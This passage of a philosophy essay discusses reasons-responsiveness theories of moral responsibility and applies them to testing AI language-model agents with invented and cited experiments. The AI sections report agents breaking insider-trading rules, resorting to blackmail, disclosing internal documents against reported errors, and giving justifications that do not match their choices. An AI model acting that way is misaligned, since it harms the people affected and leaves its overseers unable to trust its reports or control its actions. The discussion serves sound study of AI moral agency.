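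We can apply all three grades to the reluctant Potter, who knows that keeping the $8,000 is wrong and hates doing it. Suppose that in each of the following situations he deliberates in his usual way and has sufficient reason to return the money.

| Situation | Does he recognise the reason? | Does he return the money for that reason? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping the money will ruin George (what actually happens) | Yes | No |
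| Keeping it will ruin George and fifty of his depositors | Yes | No |
| Billy is on his way back with the sheriff | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping it will cost Potter a $20,000 contract | Yes | Yes |
| Keeping it will cost Potter a $30,000 contract | Yes | Yes |

The first two rows show that Potter isn't strongly responsive. He is weakly responsive, since a single "yes" in the last column is enough. He is also moderately responsive, because anyone could understand the pattern of reasons he recognises, some of them are moral, and he acts on at least one. If he would see a reason to return the money only if the contract were worth exactly $20,000, he would still be weakly responsive but no longer moderately responsive.

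It is harder to tell whether the indifferent Potter can respond to reasons. He knows that keeping the money is wrong, but he may not think that is reason enough to return it. He can still be moderately responsive if some other moral reason would strike him as sufficient, such as that a child would die without the money. If no moral reason ever would, he starts to resemble a psychopath, and it becomes unclear whether knowing that an act is wrong is enough for him to count as receptive to moral reasons.

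Todd and Tognazzini think that even moderate responsiveness is too easy to satisfy. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them but, inexplicably, he can't see this about yours. He recognises so many other reasons that he seems to be moderately responsive. Yet they think it would be unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't have recognised. Fischer and Ravizza could reply that Tony's pattern is too odd to be understandable. But then he wouldn't be responsible for slapping someone else either, even though he can see why he shouldn't.

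One repair would be to say that anyone who can recognise one reason of a given type, such as someone's pain, can recognise every reason of that type. Todd and Tognazzini find this plausible but point out that Tony could then be unable to recognise any reason of the relevant type. They prefer to add the condition that the agent must be able to recognise the actual reason against the act.

This condition matters for the convinced Potter, who doesn't think George's ruin is a good enough reason to return the money. He would be responsible only if his way of deliberating could have led him to see that it is, which takes us back to the dispute between FitzPatrick and Levy about what we could expect of him. Anyone who accepts Talbert's account of Potter will also reject the verdict on Tony, because Tony knows that the slap will hurt you and treats your pain as if it didn't count.

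### Making the mechanism one's own

Suppose a neurosurgeon secretly gives a generous man Potter's way of deliberating, and the next morning he finds $8,000 and keeps it. His deliberation may be moderately responsive to reasons, but Fischer and Ravizza also require that the mechanism be his own. Fischer says people make a mechanism their own by *taking responsibility* for it, usually as part of growing up. They come to believe that their choices affect the world and that they are fair targets of attitudes such as resentment for what they choose. The generous man has never done this for his new way of deliberating.

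This condition makes responsibility depend on the agent's history, and Michael Bratman doubts that it should. He imagines that a neurosurgeon operates on him without his consent and leaves him with well-ordered desires that respond strongly to reasons. He says that she has wronged him but may still have produced a responsible agent.

The condition also makes responsibility depend on how agents see themselves. Alfred Mele objects to this with the example of Phil, who becomes convinced on reflection that nobody is ever morally responsible, but still cares about other people and controls what he does. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that Phil isn't responsible. They compare him to an addict who takes a drug because he knows he can't resist it, and to a sailor who knows his rudder is broken. They think all three lack a kind of engagement with what they do.

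The comparison isn't very convincing. The addict and the sailor are right that they can't change what happens, while Phil knows that his choices make a difference. On Fischer and Ravizza's theory, if Potter came to believe from reading philosophy that nobody is a fair target for blame, he would no longer be one, even though he would give George's ruin as little weight as before. They admit that this is among the most contentious parts of their theory, and one can reject it while keeping their account of responsiveness.

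### Would not or could not

Someone who knowingly does wrong has recognised a reason not to do it, so there is little doubt that he is receptive to that reason. But he didn't act on it, and he may claim that he couldn't. The reluctant Potter could say that he saw what he was doing to George and was unable to stop himself. How could George tell whether Potter was unable to stop or just unwilling?

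Fischer and Ravizza answer that reactivity is "all of a piece", meaning that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise can react to any. Potter would have returned the money if the sheriff had been on his way, so he could have returned it for George's sake but wasn't willing to. This is why they think one situation is enough to establish reactivity, while receptivity requires a pattern.

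Mele tests this answer on Fred, whose agoraphobia is so severe that he hasn't left his house in ten years, despite his family's efforts. He misses his daughter's wedding because of it. But Fred is more afraid of fire than of going out, and if his house had been burning that day, he would have left it and gone to the wedding. He is therefore weakly reactive, and if anyone who can react to one reason to do something can react to any other reason to do it, he was able to go for his daughter's sake.

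Fischer and Ravizza accept this and say that Fred is morally responsible for staying at home, but they deny that he is blameworthy. In their terms, being responsible for an act only makes someone a candidate for praise or blame, and people can be responsible for morally neutral acts. They add that Fred differs importantly from someone with truly irresistible urges, or someone whose brain another person is controlling.

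This may be right about Fred, but it makes their answer much less useful in Potter's case. George wants to know whether Potter was able to return the money in a sense that would make blame fitting. If Fred was able to go to the wedding and still isn't blameworthy for missing it, then showing that Potter was able to return the money doesn't settle whether he is blameworthy for keeping it.

Todd and Tognazzini name McKenna, Watson and Derk Pereboom among the many critics of the claim that reactivity is all of a piece, meaning that someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any. One reason to doubt it is that an extreme incentive may give someone a new ability as well as a reason. A father who once lifted a car off his child may not be able to lift it to change a tyre. Similarly, terror may give Fred an ability to leave the house that he ordinarily lacks.

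Without an independent way to decide when two mechanisms are of the same kind, we can't clearly settle either man's case with the theory. A defender could say that terror replaces Fred's usual mechanism with a different one, so we can't infer from the fire what he could do for his daughter. But Potter's fear of the sheriff might also replace his usual mechanism, and then we couldn't infer from his response to the sheriff what he could do for George.

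One can also doubt that the ability to act on one type of reason carries over to another. According to *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015), psychopathy suggests that receptivity and reactivity each divide into at least two systems. If so, a man might respond readily to threats against himself but be unable to respond to threats against anyone else.

McKenna suggests making the reactivity requirement stronger, but still weaker than the receptivity requirement. Fred might then fail it, since hardly anything short of a fire would get him out of the house. McKenna credits Mele with pointing out that it is hard to say how much weaker the reactivity requirement can be. Todd and Tognazzini report that Fischer has since argued that his basic theory can survive without the claim that someone who can act on one sufficient reason to do otherwise can act on any such reason.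 But if he drops that claim, he needs another way to distinguish people who won't act on a reason from people who can't.

George would learn more by asking how Potter would respond to reasons *similar* to the one he ignored. If the reluctant Potter would have returned the $8,000 to save his own nephew from prison, then he can give up that much money to spare someone else, and his failure to do so for George looks like unwillingness. If instead he has asked his clerk to lock away any money that isn't his, and still takes a few cents whenever he gets the chance, even from people he loves, it is more plausible that he can't help it. This evidence isn't conclusive, because he might find it easier to act for someone he loves, but it is better evidence than his response to the sheriff.

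### General powers and fair opportunity

On Wallace's account, blame requires two powers of reflective self-control: the power to grasp and apply moral reasons, and the power to control one's conduct by them. These correspond roughly to receptivity and reactivity. But Wallace attributes the powers to the person, while Fischer and Ravizza attribute responsiveness to the mechanism that produces a particular act.

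A person can have a general power without using it, as someone who can speak French still has that ability while she is speaking English. So Wallace can look at how Potter manages the rest of his life, and doesn't need to show that Potter's deliberation would have led him to return the money in some special situation. If Potter keeps inconvenient promises and controls his temper when he chooses to, he has the powers, and his failure to use them on this occasion doesn't show otherwise.

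The disadvantage is that a general power may not be available when someone needs it. Fred probably grasps moral reasons as well as anyone and may act on them reliably inside his own house, but his phobia blocks him in one area of life. Kelly's case of the strained parent who yells at a child raises the same problem. Someone who relies only on general powers may therefore infer too much from a person's success in other situations, as Fischer and Ravizza do from one imagined success.

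Brink and Nelkin's account of excuses considers a person's situation as well as his capacity. Potter's clerk hides the money because a gangster has threatened him, but he sees what will happen to George and would refuse if he were threatened only with a scolding. His deliberation is therefore moderately responsive to reasons by Fischer and Ravizza's definition, so they have to leave the effect of the threat to a separate theory of blameworthiness. Brink and Nelkin can say directly that the threat may have left the clerk without a fair opportunity to do right.

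Considering the two together also helps with people whose capacity is weak but not absent. Most guests have a fair chance to attend a wedding in a crowded church, but Fred may not. We still have to judge how much difficulty is compatible with a fair chance, because the idea of a capacity doesn't settle that.

### Degrees of responsibility

If difficulty matters, responsibility seems to come in degrees. Coates and Swenson illustrate this with two friends who promise to collect you from the airport and don't turn up. Marcia has serious but not debilitating depression and couldn't get herself off the couch. Thomas knew he ought to come but stayed home to watch one of his favourite films on television. Both are moderately responsive to reasons, since either would have left home to escape a fire or collect a million dollars. Still, Marcia seems less blameworthy than Thomas.

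Fischer and Ravizza treat responsibility as a threshold and allow only praise and blame to come in degrees. But in their reply to Mele, they suggest that the drastic incentive Fred needs could help explain why he isn't blameworthy. Coates and Swenson develop a similar thought into a measure of responsibility. They consider *possible worlds*, or ways things could have been, in which the mechanism behind the act responds to a sufficient reason to do otherwise. The closest of these worlds is the one most similar to the actual world in the respects that matter, and the more similar it is, the more responsible they take the agent to be.

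Thomas would have come if the film had been a little duller or if he had been feeling slightly less lazy, so the nearest world in which he responds is close. Marcia's depression would have kept her on the couch through much larger changes, so hers is far away. In their view, this difference is what we mean when we say it was *harder* for her to come.

The measure has to leave out some differences between worlds. In the case of the two murderers, the neuroscientist makes it much harder for the first man to avoid killing, yet he is as blameworthy as the second. Coates and Swenson therefore compare only the chains of causes that lead to the act. The neuroscientist never intervenes, so she doesn't affect how near the first man came to responding to reasons.

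They don't think nearness can explain every case. In one example, Alexandra, who is fourteen, and Davis, who is thirty-seven, have each robbed a convenience store. Either would have refrained if they had noticed a security camera, so they are about equally reactive in this respect. But teenagers are usually sensitive to fewer moral reasons and apply them less consistently, so Alexandra is less *receptive* and therefore less responsible.

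Coates and Swenson themselves raise a difficulty for this second measure. A racist may be less receptive to moral reasons than other people are, since he doesn't see why he should treat everyone equally. If that makes him less responsible, the measure seems to protect just the kind of person others resent most. One reply is that it matters *why* someone is unreceptive. Alexandra hasn't had time to learn, while an adult racist may have had many chances to learn and ignored them. But this reply depends on his past, so it won't cover a racist who never had such chances.

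The first measure also has an odd consequence. The indifferent Potter might have returned the money if he had seen the slightest risk to his own reputation, so he responds to a sufficient reason in a very near world. The measure therefore counts him as highly responsible, which seems right. But it would also count a man as highly reactive if he responded instantly to any risk to himself and was quite unable to respond to another person's pain.

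### Whether psychopaths can be blameworthy

Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose features include a lack of remorse and of concern for other people. Many psychopaths can say what the rules are but may not grasp why they matter. Philosophers debating blame usually discuss an idealised psychopath, whom Talbert (2021) describes in *Psychopaths and Symmetry* as generally rational but constitutionally unable to see other people's pain as a reason not to hurt them. Such a person plans well and knows what his acts will do to others. If he can't recognise any moral reasons, he isn't moderately responsive to reasons, so on Fischer and Ravizza's theory he isn't responsible for anything he does.

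The main positions differ over whether his conduct can be cruel and whether his victims can fittingly resent him.

| | Can a psychopath be cruel? | Is resentment fitting? |
|---|---|---|
| Watson | Yes | No |
| Talbert, Scanlon and Angela Smith | Yes | Yes |
| Nelkin | No | No |

Watson thinks that psychopaths can be cruel because they can reflect on the pain they cause and stand behind it. But they lack the capacity for mutual recognition that would make it intelligible to hold them to moral demands. David Shoemaker also connects blame with communication, and he emphasises the kind of empathy that would let a wrongdoer feel what the victim feels. Macnamara, in *Blame, Communication, and Morally Responsible Agency*, reconstructs the argument that these views share:

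1. Responsible agents are agents who are eligible for blame.
2. Blame, in the form of resentment or indignation, is a message addressed to the wrongdoer.
3. Someone is eligible to be the addressee of a message only if he is able to respond to it in the way it seeks.
4. Resentment seeks a sincere admission of fault, usually by feeling guilty and making amends.
5. Only someone who can appreciate moral reasons can respond in that way.
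6. So only someone who can appreciate moral reasons is a responsible agent.

Scanlon objects that unexpressed resentment isn't a communication. Macnamara answers that a message can exist before anyone sends it, like an email in the drafts folder or a "No Trespassing" sign still in the garage. This is a good defence of the second claim, but it seems to weaken the third. A "No Trespassing" sign is useless to a man who can't read, but he is still trespassing. George's resentment of a psychopath might likewise be useless as a message but accurate about how the psychopath treated him.

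Nelkin's objection is more basic, because she denies that the psychopath shows the kind of ill will that resentment is about. Talbert had extended his argument about Potter to psychopaths. He thinks their implicit judgements about their victims' pain convey contempt. Nelkin replies that a *lack of respect* isn't the same as *disrespect*. She borrows Watson's example of Psychlops, a creature whose only practical judgements are about what is tasty and how to get it. If Psychlops eats you, it gives your death no weight, but it is too simple to be malicious.

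Watson and Talbert both think that human psychopaths differ from Psychlops because they live among us as relatives, colleagues and rivals, and can oppose someone's aims just because that person has them. Nelkin grants that psychopaths are far more sophisticated than Psychlops but doesn't see how this helps Watson and Talbert's case, since psychopaths are no more able to treat another person's interests as a reason.

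Nelkin supports her view by comparing cruelty with kindness. A psychopath might enjoy seeing other people have a good time and so help them to have one. Nelkin thinks he wouldn't be kind, because he would do nothing for their sake. If kindness requires an ability to see other people's interests as reasons, cruelty should require it too. Talbert answers that something close to gratitude might still be fitting. We don't withdraw our thanks to a stranger who helped us when we learn that he enjoyed it. Similarly, even if resentment proper is a response only to people with moral understanding, a very similar emotion may fit a rational agent who deliberately sets himself against us.

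The comparison with kindness also matters less to the two-step argument than to Nelkin's dispute with Talbert. Potter would have to give George's good some weight for its own sake to be kind to him, but only has to give it less weight than it deserves to disregard him. A psychopath gives it none, so even if psychopaths are incapable of cruelty, they satisfy the first step. The question is then whether their disregard is enough for blame.

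Talbert's last objection is that Nelkin's account of indifference doesn't fit many ordinary wrongdoers. Nelkin says indifference is especially offensive because the indifferent person is aware of a moral consideration and doesn't care. But many ordinary wrongdoers lack this awareness, because they have the capacity for moral understanding and don't use it. Suppose two people injure you to get what they want, and neither thinks about whether it is wrong. One could have seen that it was wrong, and the other is a psychopath. They foresaw the same injury and acted for the same reasons. If an act shows ill will only when the agent understands the moral claim against it, neither of them shows any. Nelkin would then have to excuse many of the people she wants to blame, and her view would move closer to Rosen's.

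She could avoid this by giving the capacity a different role. The ability to see that the act was wrong may matter because it gave the first attacker a fair opportunity to avoid it, even if it adds nothing to what his act meant. Brink and Nelkin mention that we might debate whether it is fair to hold psychopaths responsible. On this version, the psychopath shows the same disregard as the first attacker and escapes blame only because blaming him would be unfair. This position is coherent, but it will persuade only those who agree with Wallace and Watson that resentment has to be fair as well as accurate.

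### What psychopathic offenders understand about rules

Levy also exempts psychopaths, but his argument depends more directly on psychological evidence. He argues that psychopaths don't understand how a moral wrong differs from breaking any other rule, so their acts can't express the ill will that moral responsibility requires. Psychologists test this understanding by asking people about moral rules, such as the rule against hitting, and conventional ones, such as the rule against talking in class. Even young children tend to think that talking in class would be all right if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting would still be wrong.

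In 1995, James Blair put questions of this kind to ten psychopathic and ten non-psychopathic offenders in secure British institutions. The non-psychopathic offenders distinguished moral from conventional rules. Surprisingly, the psychopaths treated the conventional rules as if they were moral. They were also less likely to mention the victim's welfare when explaining why an act was wrong. Blair suggested that they may have wanted to show that they had reformed. If so, they may have understood the difference and had a motive to hide it.

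Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove this motive in a 2012 study of 109 offenders in prison. They told the offenders how many of the listed acts other people had judged morally wrong, so that nobody could do well by calling everything wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score did. A 2018 meta-analysis by Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found only small associations between psychopathy and people's moral judgements more generally.

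These results weaken the evidence for Levy's premise, but they don't show that psychopathic offenders are receptive to moral reasons. A colour-blind driver can learn that the top light means stop, and a psychopath might similarly learn which acts other people call morally wrong. Blair's finding about how psychopaths explained their answers is closer to what Nelkin and Watson have in mind, since it concerns whether psychopaths see the victim's suffering as what makes the act wrong, but it comes from a comparison of only twenty men.

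Sorting acts correctly also doesn't show that someone can *act* on a moral reason. To test reactivity, experimenters would have to give offenders a chance to spare someone else by making a sacrifice themselves, with no prospect of reward or punishment. An offender who made such sacrifices would be hard to exempt on grounds of incapacity. One who never made them might be unable to care about other people or, like the indifferent Potter, merely unwilling to sacrifice anything for them.

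## Testing whether an AI system responds to reasons

Fischer and Ravizza's test of responsiveness depends on what someone would do in many situations that differ from the actual one. We can't rerun the afternoon on which Potter found the $8,000 with one fact changed, so with people we mostly have to imagine the answers. Language models are easier to test. A language model is a program that learns from a huge amount of text and then continues whatever text, or *prompt*, a user gives it. Experimenters can start it from exactly the same point thousands of times and change one sentence of the prompt.

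Developers turn a language model into an agent by connecting it to tools, so that its output can send an email or move money. To meet the capacity condition, the agent would have to recognise moral reasons in an understandable pattern of situations and act on at least some of them. Dai (2024), in *Beyond Personhood*, applies three related conditions from Christian List and Philip Pettit's book on group agents. A responsible agent faces a choice that matters morally, can judge the options, and has the control needed to choose between them. Dai allows that a language model might meet the first two conditions but doubts that it has the control, because a system could represent a moral judgement correctly and still be unable to act on it.

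### A test with invented numbers

Suppose a company uses a language model to manage its payments, with standing instructions to keep the company's cash balance as high as possible until the end of the month. Another firm sends it $8,000 by mistake. The agent can return the money at once or hold it until the month ends. We could test it as follows:

1. Write one version in which the other firm says it is happy to wait, and another in which it will go bankrupt tomorrow without the money. Keep everything else the same.
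2. Rewrite both versions in different words without changing any facts.
3. Run each of the four versions 100 times, since a model's output usually varies from run to run.
4. Record whether the model mentions the harm to the other firm as a reason to return the money at once.
5. Record whether it returns the money at once.

The table gives invented results for four models, as percentages of runs. In each pair, the first number is for the firm that can wait and the second is for the firm that can't.

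| | Mentions the harm | Returns the money, first wording | Returns the money, second wording | Effect of the facts | Effect of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5 / 95 | 10 / 88 | 12 / 90 | 78 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 / 95 | 10 / 14 | 12 / 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Model C | 5 / 11 | 10 / 14 | 12 / 16 | 4 | 2 |
| Model D | 5 / 95 | 10 / 16 | 80 / 86 | 6 | 70 |

The effect of the facts is how much the threat of bankruptcy changes the rate at which the model returns the money, averaged over the two wordings. The effect of the wording is how much rewriting changes that rate when the facts stay the same.

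Model A seems to recognise the reason and act on it. Model B seems receptive to the reason but doesn't react to it. It might still react to other reasons, as the reluctant Potter would to news of the sheriff, so we should also try telling it that an auditor will check the account tonight. Model C rarely mentions the reason, so we can't tell whether it would act on the reason after recognising it. Model D mentions the harm as often as Model A does, but the wording largely determines what it does. An experimenter who used only the second wording would see Model D return the money to the desperate firm 86 per cent of the time and might think it conscientious.

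Testing a model on two versions of the facts gives only one contrast, which isn't enough to show the pattern that receptivity to reasons requires. We could raise the harm in steps and check that a model that responds to losses of $5,000 and $50,000 also responds to one of $20,000. Mentioning a reason is also only rough evidence of recognising it, because a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

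Experimenters must decide in advance which facts *ought* to make a difference. Porter (2024) argued in *Moral Agency in Silico* that language models have a form of free will because they revise their answers to moral dilemmas when the experimenter adds new considerations, such as a personal relationship or social pressure. On Porter's test, a model that never changed its decisions would count against this hypothesis. But giving in to social pressure is often a failure to respond to reasons. A model that abandons a correct answer because someone insists on a wrong one is more like Model D than Model A.

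### Recognising what matters

In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested something close to receptivity. They gave six language models and a group of lay people twelve short moral stories from published research. They asked each model and person to list the morally relevant features, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion, and say what further information would help. Then 590 other people compared the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the lay people on any of the five tasks, and four did better at identifying the relevant features.

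The researchers suspected that the stories had made this too easy, because published examples tend to leave out irrelevant detail and use words like "steal" that point to the moral problem. They repeated the experiment with twelve new stories that buried the relevant features among irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. This time, three of the six models did significantly worse than the lay people at finding what mattered. For Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the estimates imply that judges would prefer its list to a lay person's about 53 per cent of the time with the old stories and 41 per cent with the new ones.

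The difference is modest, and the researchers made the comparison harder for the models by picking the best human answer to each story. But the difference suggests that some models from early 2025 relied on cues that real situations often lack.

*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) gives a more optimistic reading of leading models' poor scores on an earlier benchmark, MoReBench. For that benchmark, people wrote guides for scoring moral analyses of 1,000 cases, and the models' open-ended answers were scored against them. The paper reports that when models were also asked to write the guides, their guides matched the human ones better than their answers had. The remaining differences may arise only because most moral problems involve many considerations. In our test, the way we ask may therefore lead a model to omit a reason it could have recognised.

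### Verdicts that change with the telling

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), the largest of these studies of wording, examines verdicts on other people's conduct. The researchers collected 2,939 posts from an internet forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Four models from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Alibaba judged the posts. The researchers then changed how the story was told, or how they asked for the verdict, and counted how many verdicts changed.

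| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| None (same question again) | 8.3% |
| Small edits to irrelevant details | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark added | 10.8% |
| Story retold from another point of view | 24.3% |
| Explanation requested before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Same instructions moved to another part of the prompt | 22.5% |
| Free-form advice instead of a fixed choice of verdicts | 55.0% |

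Small edits to the posts changed the models' verdicts no more than asking again did. Retelling the story changed them considerably more, although two people who checked a sample of 100 altered posts agreed that all of them kept the central conflict. Point of view can be a reason to change a verdict, since someone telling a story about himself may leave out what he did wrong, and a reader might reasonably allow for that. But it is hard to see any moral reason to change a verdict because the same instructions appear in a different part of the prompt. The figure for free-form advice is the least reliable, since another model had to sort the advice into verdicts.

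The models changed their verdicts in 8.9 per cent of the altered posts when they had first found the other party at fault, and in 54 per cent when they had first found nobody at fault. Many of the changes therefore came in close cases, where a thoughtful person might waver too. Four models designed to reason at length before answering still changed 19.4 per cent of their verdicts when the researchers varied how they asked.

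### Acting on the reasons

These results concern models' judgements, but an agent also has to act on its judgements. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that the gap between what models judge and what they do widens sharply when they act as agents. Models that score well on tests of moral judgement can behave destructively when they face conflicting goals or social pressure.

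*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes a way to measure the gap between a model's judgement and its actions. The experimenter first asks the model, as an observer, whether an action would be wrong, then makes the model the agent in the same situation and logs what it does. Because the model's own verdict is the standard, the experimenter can detect an inconsistency without first establishing what is right.

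A model that fails this test looks akratic, but it may not be. Its earlier verdict doesn't show what its judgement was when it acted, as with the man who lied to his wife at dinner. We could ask for the verdict just before the model acts, but asking might change what it does.

*Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) compares the justifications that models give with the actions they choose, using more than 600 responses by 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Some models systematically gave justifications that didn't match their choices. The dilemmas were hypothetical, so these choices are weaker evidence about reactivity than logged actions would be.

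The experiment closest to our invented one is by Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*. They put nine models in three simulated jobs:

- An environmental monitor detects a chemical leak, but its instructions are to wait for legal review before intervening.
- A technical-support agent has instructions to recommend suitable upgrades and is dealing with a confused elderly customer who has already declined one because of the cost.
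- An agent for a financial service has instructions to send customers a link to the privacy policy, but a customer wants a direct answer.

For each job, the situation was written in five ways and at five levels of stakes, and each of the 25 combinations was run 100 times per model. The tests also included versions in which everyone affected and everyone with authority favoured the same option.

The researchers scored four properties. *Stability* is high when the model takes an action equally often under different wordings. *Monotonicity* is high when raising the stakes moves the rate of an action in one direction. If the rate went from 10 to 30, 20, 50 and then 90 per cent, the score would be the net change of 80 points divided by the total movement of 100, or 0.8, before a correction for random noise. *Decisiveness* is 0 when the model acts half the time and 1 when it always does the same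 thing. *Pareto viability* is 2*c* − 1, where *c* is how often the model chooses the option that everyone favours.

Raising the stakes usually changed the models' behaviour in a consistent direction. Monotonicity fell below 0.9 in only 5 of the 27 combinations of model and job. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the upgrade 96 per cent of the time when it cost almost nothing, and 2 per cent of the time when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. This looks like responsiveness to a reason. But at one level of stakes in one job, changing only the wording shifted the same model's rate of acting by 99 percentage points. Eight of the nine models had a shift of more than 50 points in at least one case. So the same model can behave like Model A in one situation and like Model D in another.

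Libert and colleagues conclude that these agents lack the coherent policy that aligning them with human values would require. It is less clear what the results show about whether the agents respond to reasons, because the researchers designed the main versions so that both options were morally defensible. If the reasons are nearly balanced, choosing according to the wording may be no worse than tossing a coin. It would be more troubling if the wording could lead an agent to act against a decisive reason.

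The versions in which everyone favours one option come closer to testing this. In the financial job, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 got a perfect score on these versions, although its overall score was the lowest of the nine models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.43, meaning it chose the favoured option about 72 per cent of the time. In some runs it still chose to give details from internal documents to the customer after the legal team had reported errors in them and the customer had asked to read the policy online. It had a stable preference for openness but failed to recognise when the reasons for it no longer applied.

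The experiment covered only three scripted jobs, each with a single decision. It didn't test people in the same scenarios, so it can't show how much steadier a human employee would have been.

### What to hold fixed

Fischer and Ravizza's test keeps the mechanism the same and varies the reasons. Fleig-Goldstein (2026), in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*, points out that it isn't clear how to identify the mechanism behind an AI system's actions, and there are at least three candidates.

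The first is the model's *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed afterwards. But the same weights can produce very different conduct. Libert and colleagues ran several models through an insider-trading scenario while varying the *temperature*, a setting that controls how random the output is. DeepSeek V3.1 broke the rules in 5.3 per cent of runs at the lowest temperature and 53.3 per cent at a middle one, while Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5 refused at every temperature. There may therefore be no single answer to whether DeepSeek V3.1's weights respond to reasons.

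Another candidate is the weights together with the prompt and settings. This fits better with how people use these systems, but the reasons also reach the model through the prompt. Telling the payments agent that the other firm will go bankrupt changes the prompt, so if the whole prompt is part of the mechanism, we can never vary a reason while keeping the mechanism the same. We could instead count only the standing instructions as part of the mechanism and treat the rest of the prompt as the situation. That line is somewhat artificial, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that moving instructions from one part of the prompt to another changed many verdicts.

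The third candidate is the character that the model plays. If we ask a model to write Mr Potter's lines, it will probably produce a refusal to return the money. That is evidence about Potter, but little evidence about how the model would handle a real payment. Even an agent's name may matter. Libert and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues in which how often an agent resorted to blackmail depended more on whether it had a name or was called "the AI system" than on whether its goals conflicted. An actor who plays Potter has a character of his own, but it is less clear whether a model has one apart from its roles. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) lists models' ability to answer from several incompatible moral perspectives among the difficulties of testing moral competence.

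The most useful thing to test seems to be the model's weights together with their standing instructions, settings and tools, because that is what a company deploys. A good result then supports a claim about that one configuration, so a company that rewrites the instructions needs to run a new test. It doesn't follow that the configuration is an appropriate target for blame.

### Reasons and talk about reasons

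Even a stable pattern of good choices might come from imitation. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* suggests that training produces "moral ventriloquism", in which models learn the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that normally underlies it. Kilov and colleagues similarly argue that a system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, so predicting those answers wouldn't make it good at mathematics.

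Philosophers who doubt that AI systems can be moral agents often distinguish acting *for* reasons from merely acting in accordance with them, as *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) notes in its survey of the debate. Testing a model on a new case can provide some evidence of which it is doing. If it has only learned what people say about returning money, it should do worse when the harm takes an unfamiliar form.

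Learning from human talk doesn't show that a model's reasons belong to someone else, since children also learn from other people which reasons matter. Fischer and Ravizza would add that an agent has to make the mechanism behind its actions its own by coming to see itself as a fair target of resentment. A model can easily say that it sees itself this way, so we would need other evidence that it does. Anyone who agrees with Bratman that a neurosurgeon could produce a responsible agent has less reason to worry about where a model's dispositions came from.

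### Keshet's argument that sampling is not choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that no evidence of this kind could make present language models responsible. His argument is about systems built on the *transformer*, the design behind most of them:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can undertake commitments.
2. Such an agent must have intrinsic intentionality and be able to regard its actions as its own.
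3. Agency of this kind is the free will that responsibility requires.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither intrinsic intentionality nor the ability to regard their actions as their own.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

*Intentionality* is the property of being about something. A thermometer's reading is about the temperature only because people interpret it that way, so its intentionality is *derived*. When someone sees a dog and thinks "There is a dog in the yard", the thought is about the dog for the person who has it, so its intentionality is *intrinsic*.

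Keshet supports the fourth premise by describing how a model works. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every next word or part of a word, and the system usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. He argues that picking at random isn't choosing, because randomness doesn't make anyone the author of the result, and that writing out intermediate reasoning only produces more text in the same way. He also thinks that training on text relates words to one another without connecting them to the world, and that adding images or sound has so far helped only a little.

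Keshet considers four replies. The first comes from Daniel Dennett's view that a system is an agent if we can usefully predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. Keshet answers that useful predictions don't show that the beliefs mean anything to the system. The second comes from functionalism, the view that a state is a belief or a desire because of the causal role it plays. He answers that a system could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. But functionalists such as Hilary Putnam and Jerry Fodor also require the states inside the system to play the right causal roles. They would deny that a system could have that whole organisation and still have states that mean nothing to it, and Keshet gives them little reason to change their minds.

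The third reply draws on Fischer and Ravizza: if free will is compatible with determinism and requires only the right responsiveness to reasons, perhaps a model could have it. Keshet accepts this standard but argues that reasons don't govern a model's behaviour because statistical correlations do. This seems to me his weakest answer. Describing a mechanism in terms of probabilities doesn't settle what it would do in different situations, just as describing Potter's brain cells wouldn't settle whether he responds to reasons. If a model reliably returned the money when it mattered, however we described the case, it would have the pattern that Fischer and Ravizza look for.

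The last reply is that models produce sophisticated moral arguments. Keshet points out that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. This is partly a prediction about behaviour, and the experiments on wording give it some support. But this criticism would not apply to a model that did reconcile them.

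Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He describes a model learning to predict human-written text, without any sampling. Developers often add a later stage of *reinforcement learning*, in which the model generates its own outputs and training makes the ones that score well more likely. This may not give the model's words intrinsic meaning, but it shows that the model's dispositions can come from the results of its own outputs as well as from patterns in human writing.

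### Testing for commitments instead

Fleig-Goldstein also thinks that responsibility requires commitments, but he wants to detect them without looking for beliefs or desires inside the system. He argues that attempts to read beliefs from a model's internal states are unreliable and will remain so for the foreseeable future. He proposes testing for *meta-reflection*, the capacity to keep pursuing a goal as well as one's limits allow when those limits change. These limits, which he calls constraints, include lack of time or memory and, for a language model, misleading information in the prompt.

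His main human example is veganism. Someone who gives up meat but eats it when a host offers it has a commitment, though a weak one. Someone else holds out until she is starving. We find the strength of a commitment by making the goal harder to achieve and seeing when the person fails. One commitment is stronger than another if it fails in only some of the situations where the other fails. If Ann eats meat only when starving, and Ben does so when starving or out of politeness, Ann's commitment is stronger. If Carl eats meat only out of politeness, we can't rank his commitment against Ann's.

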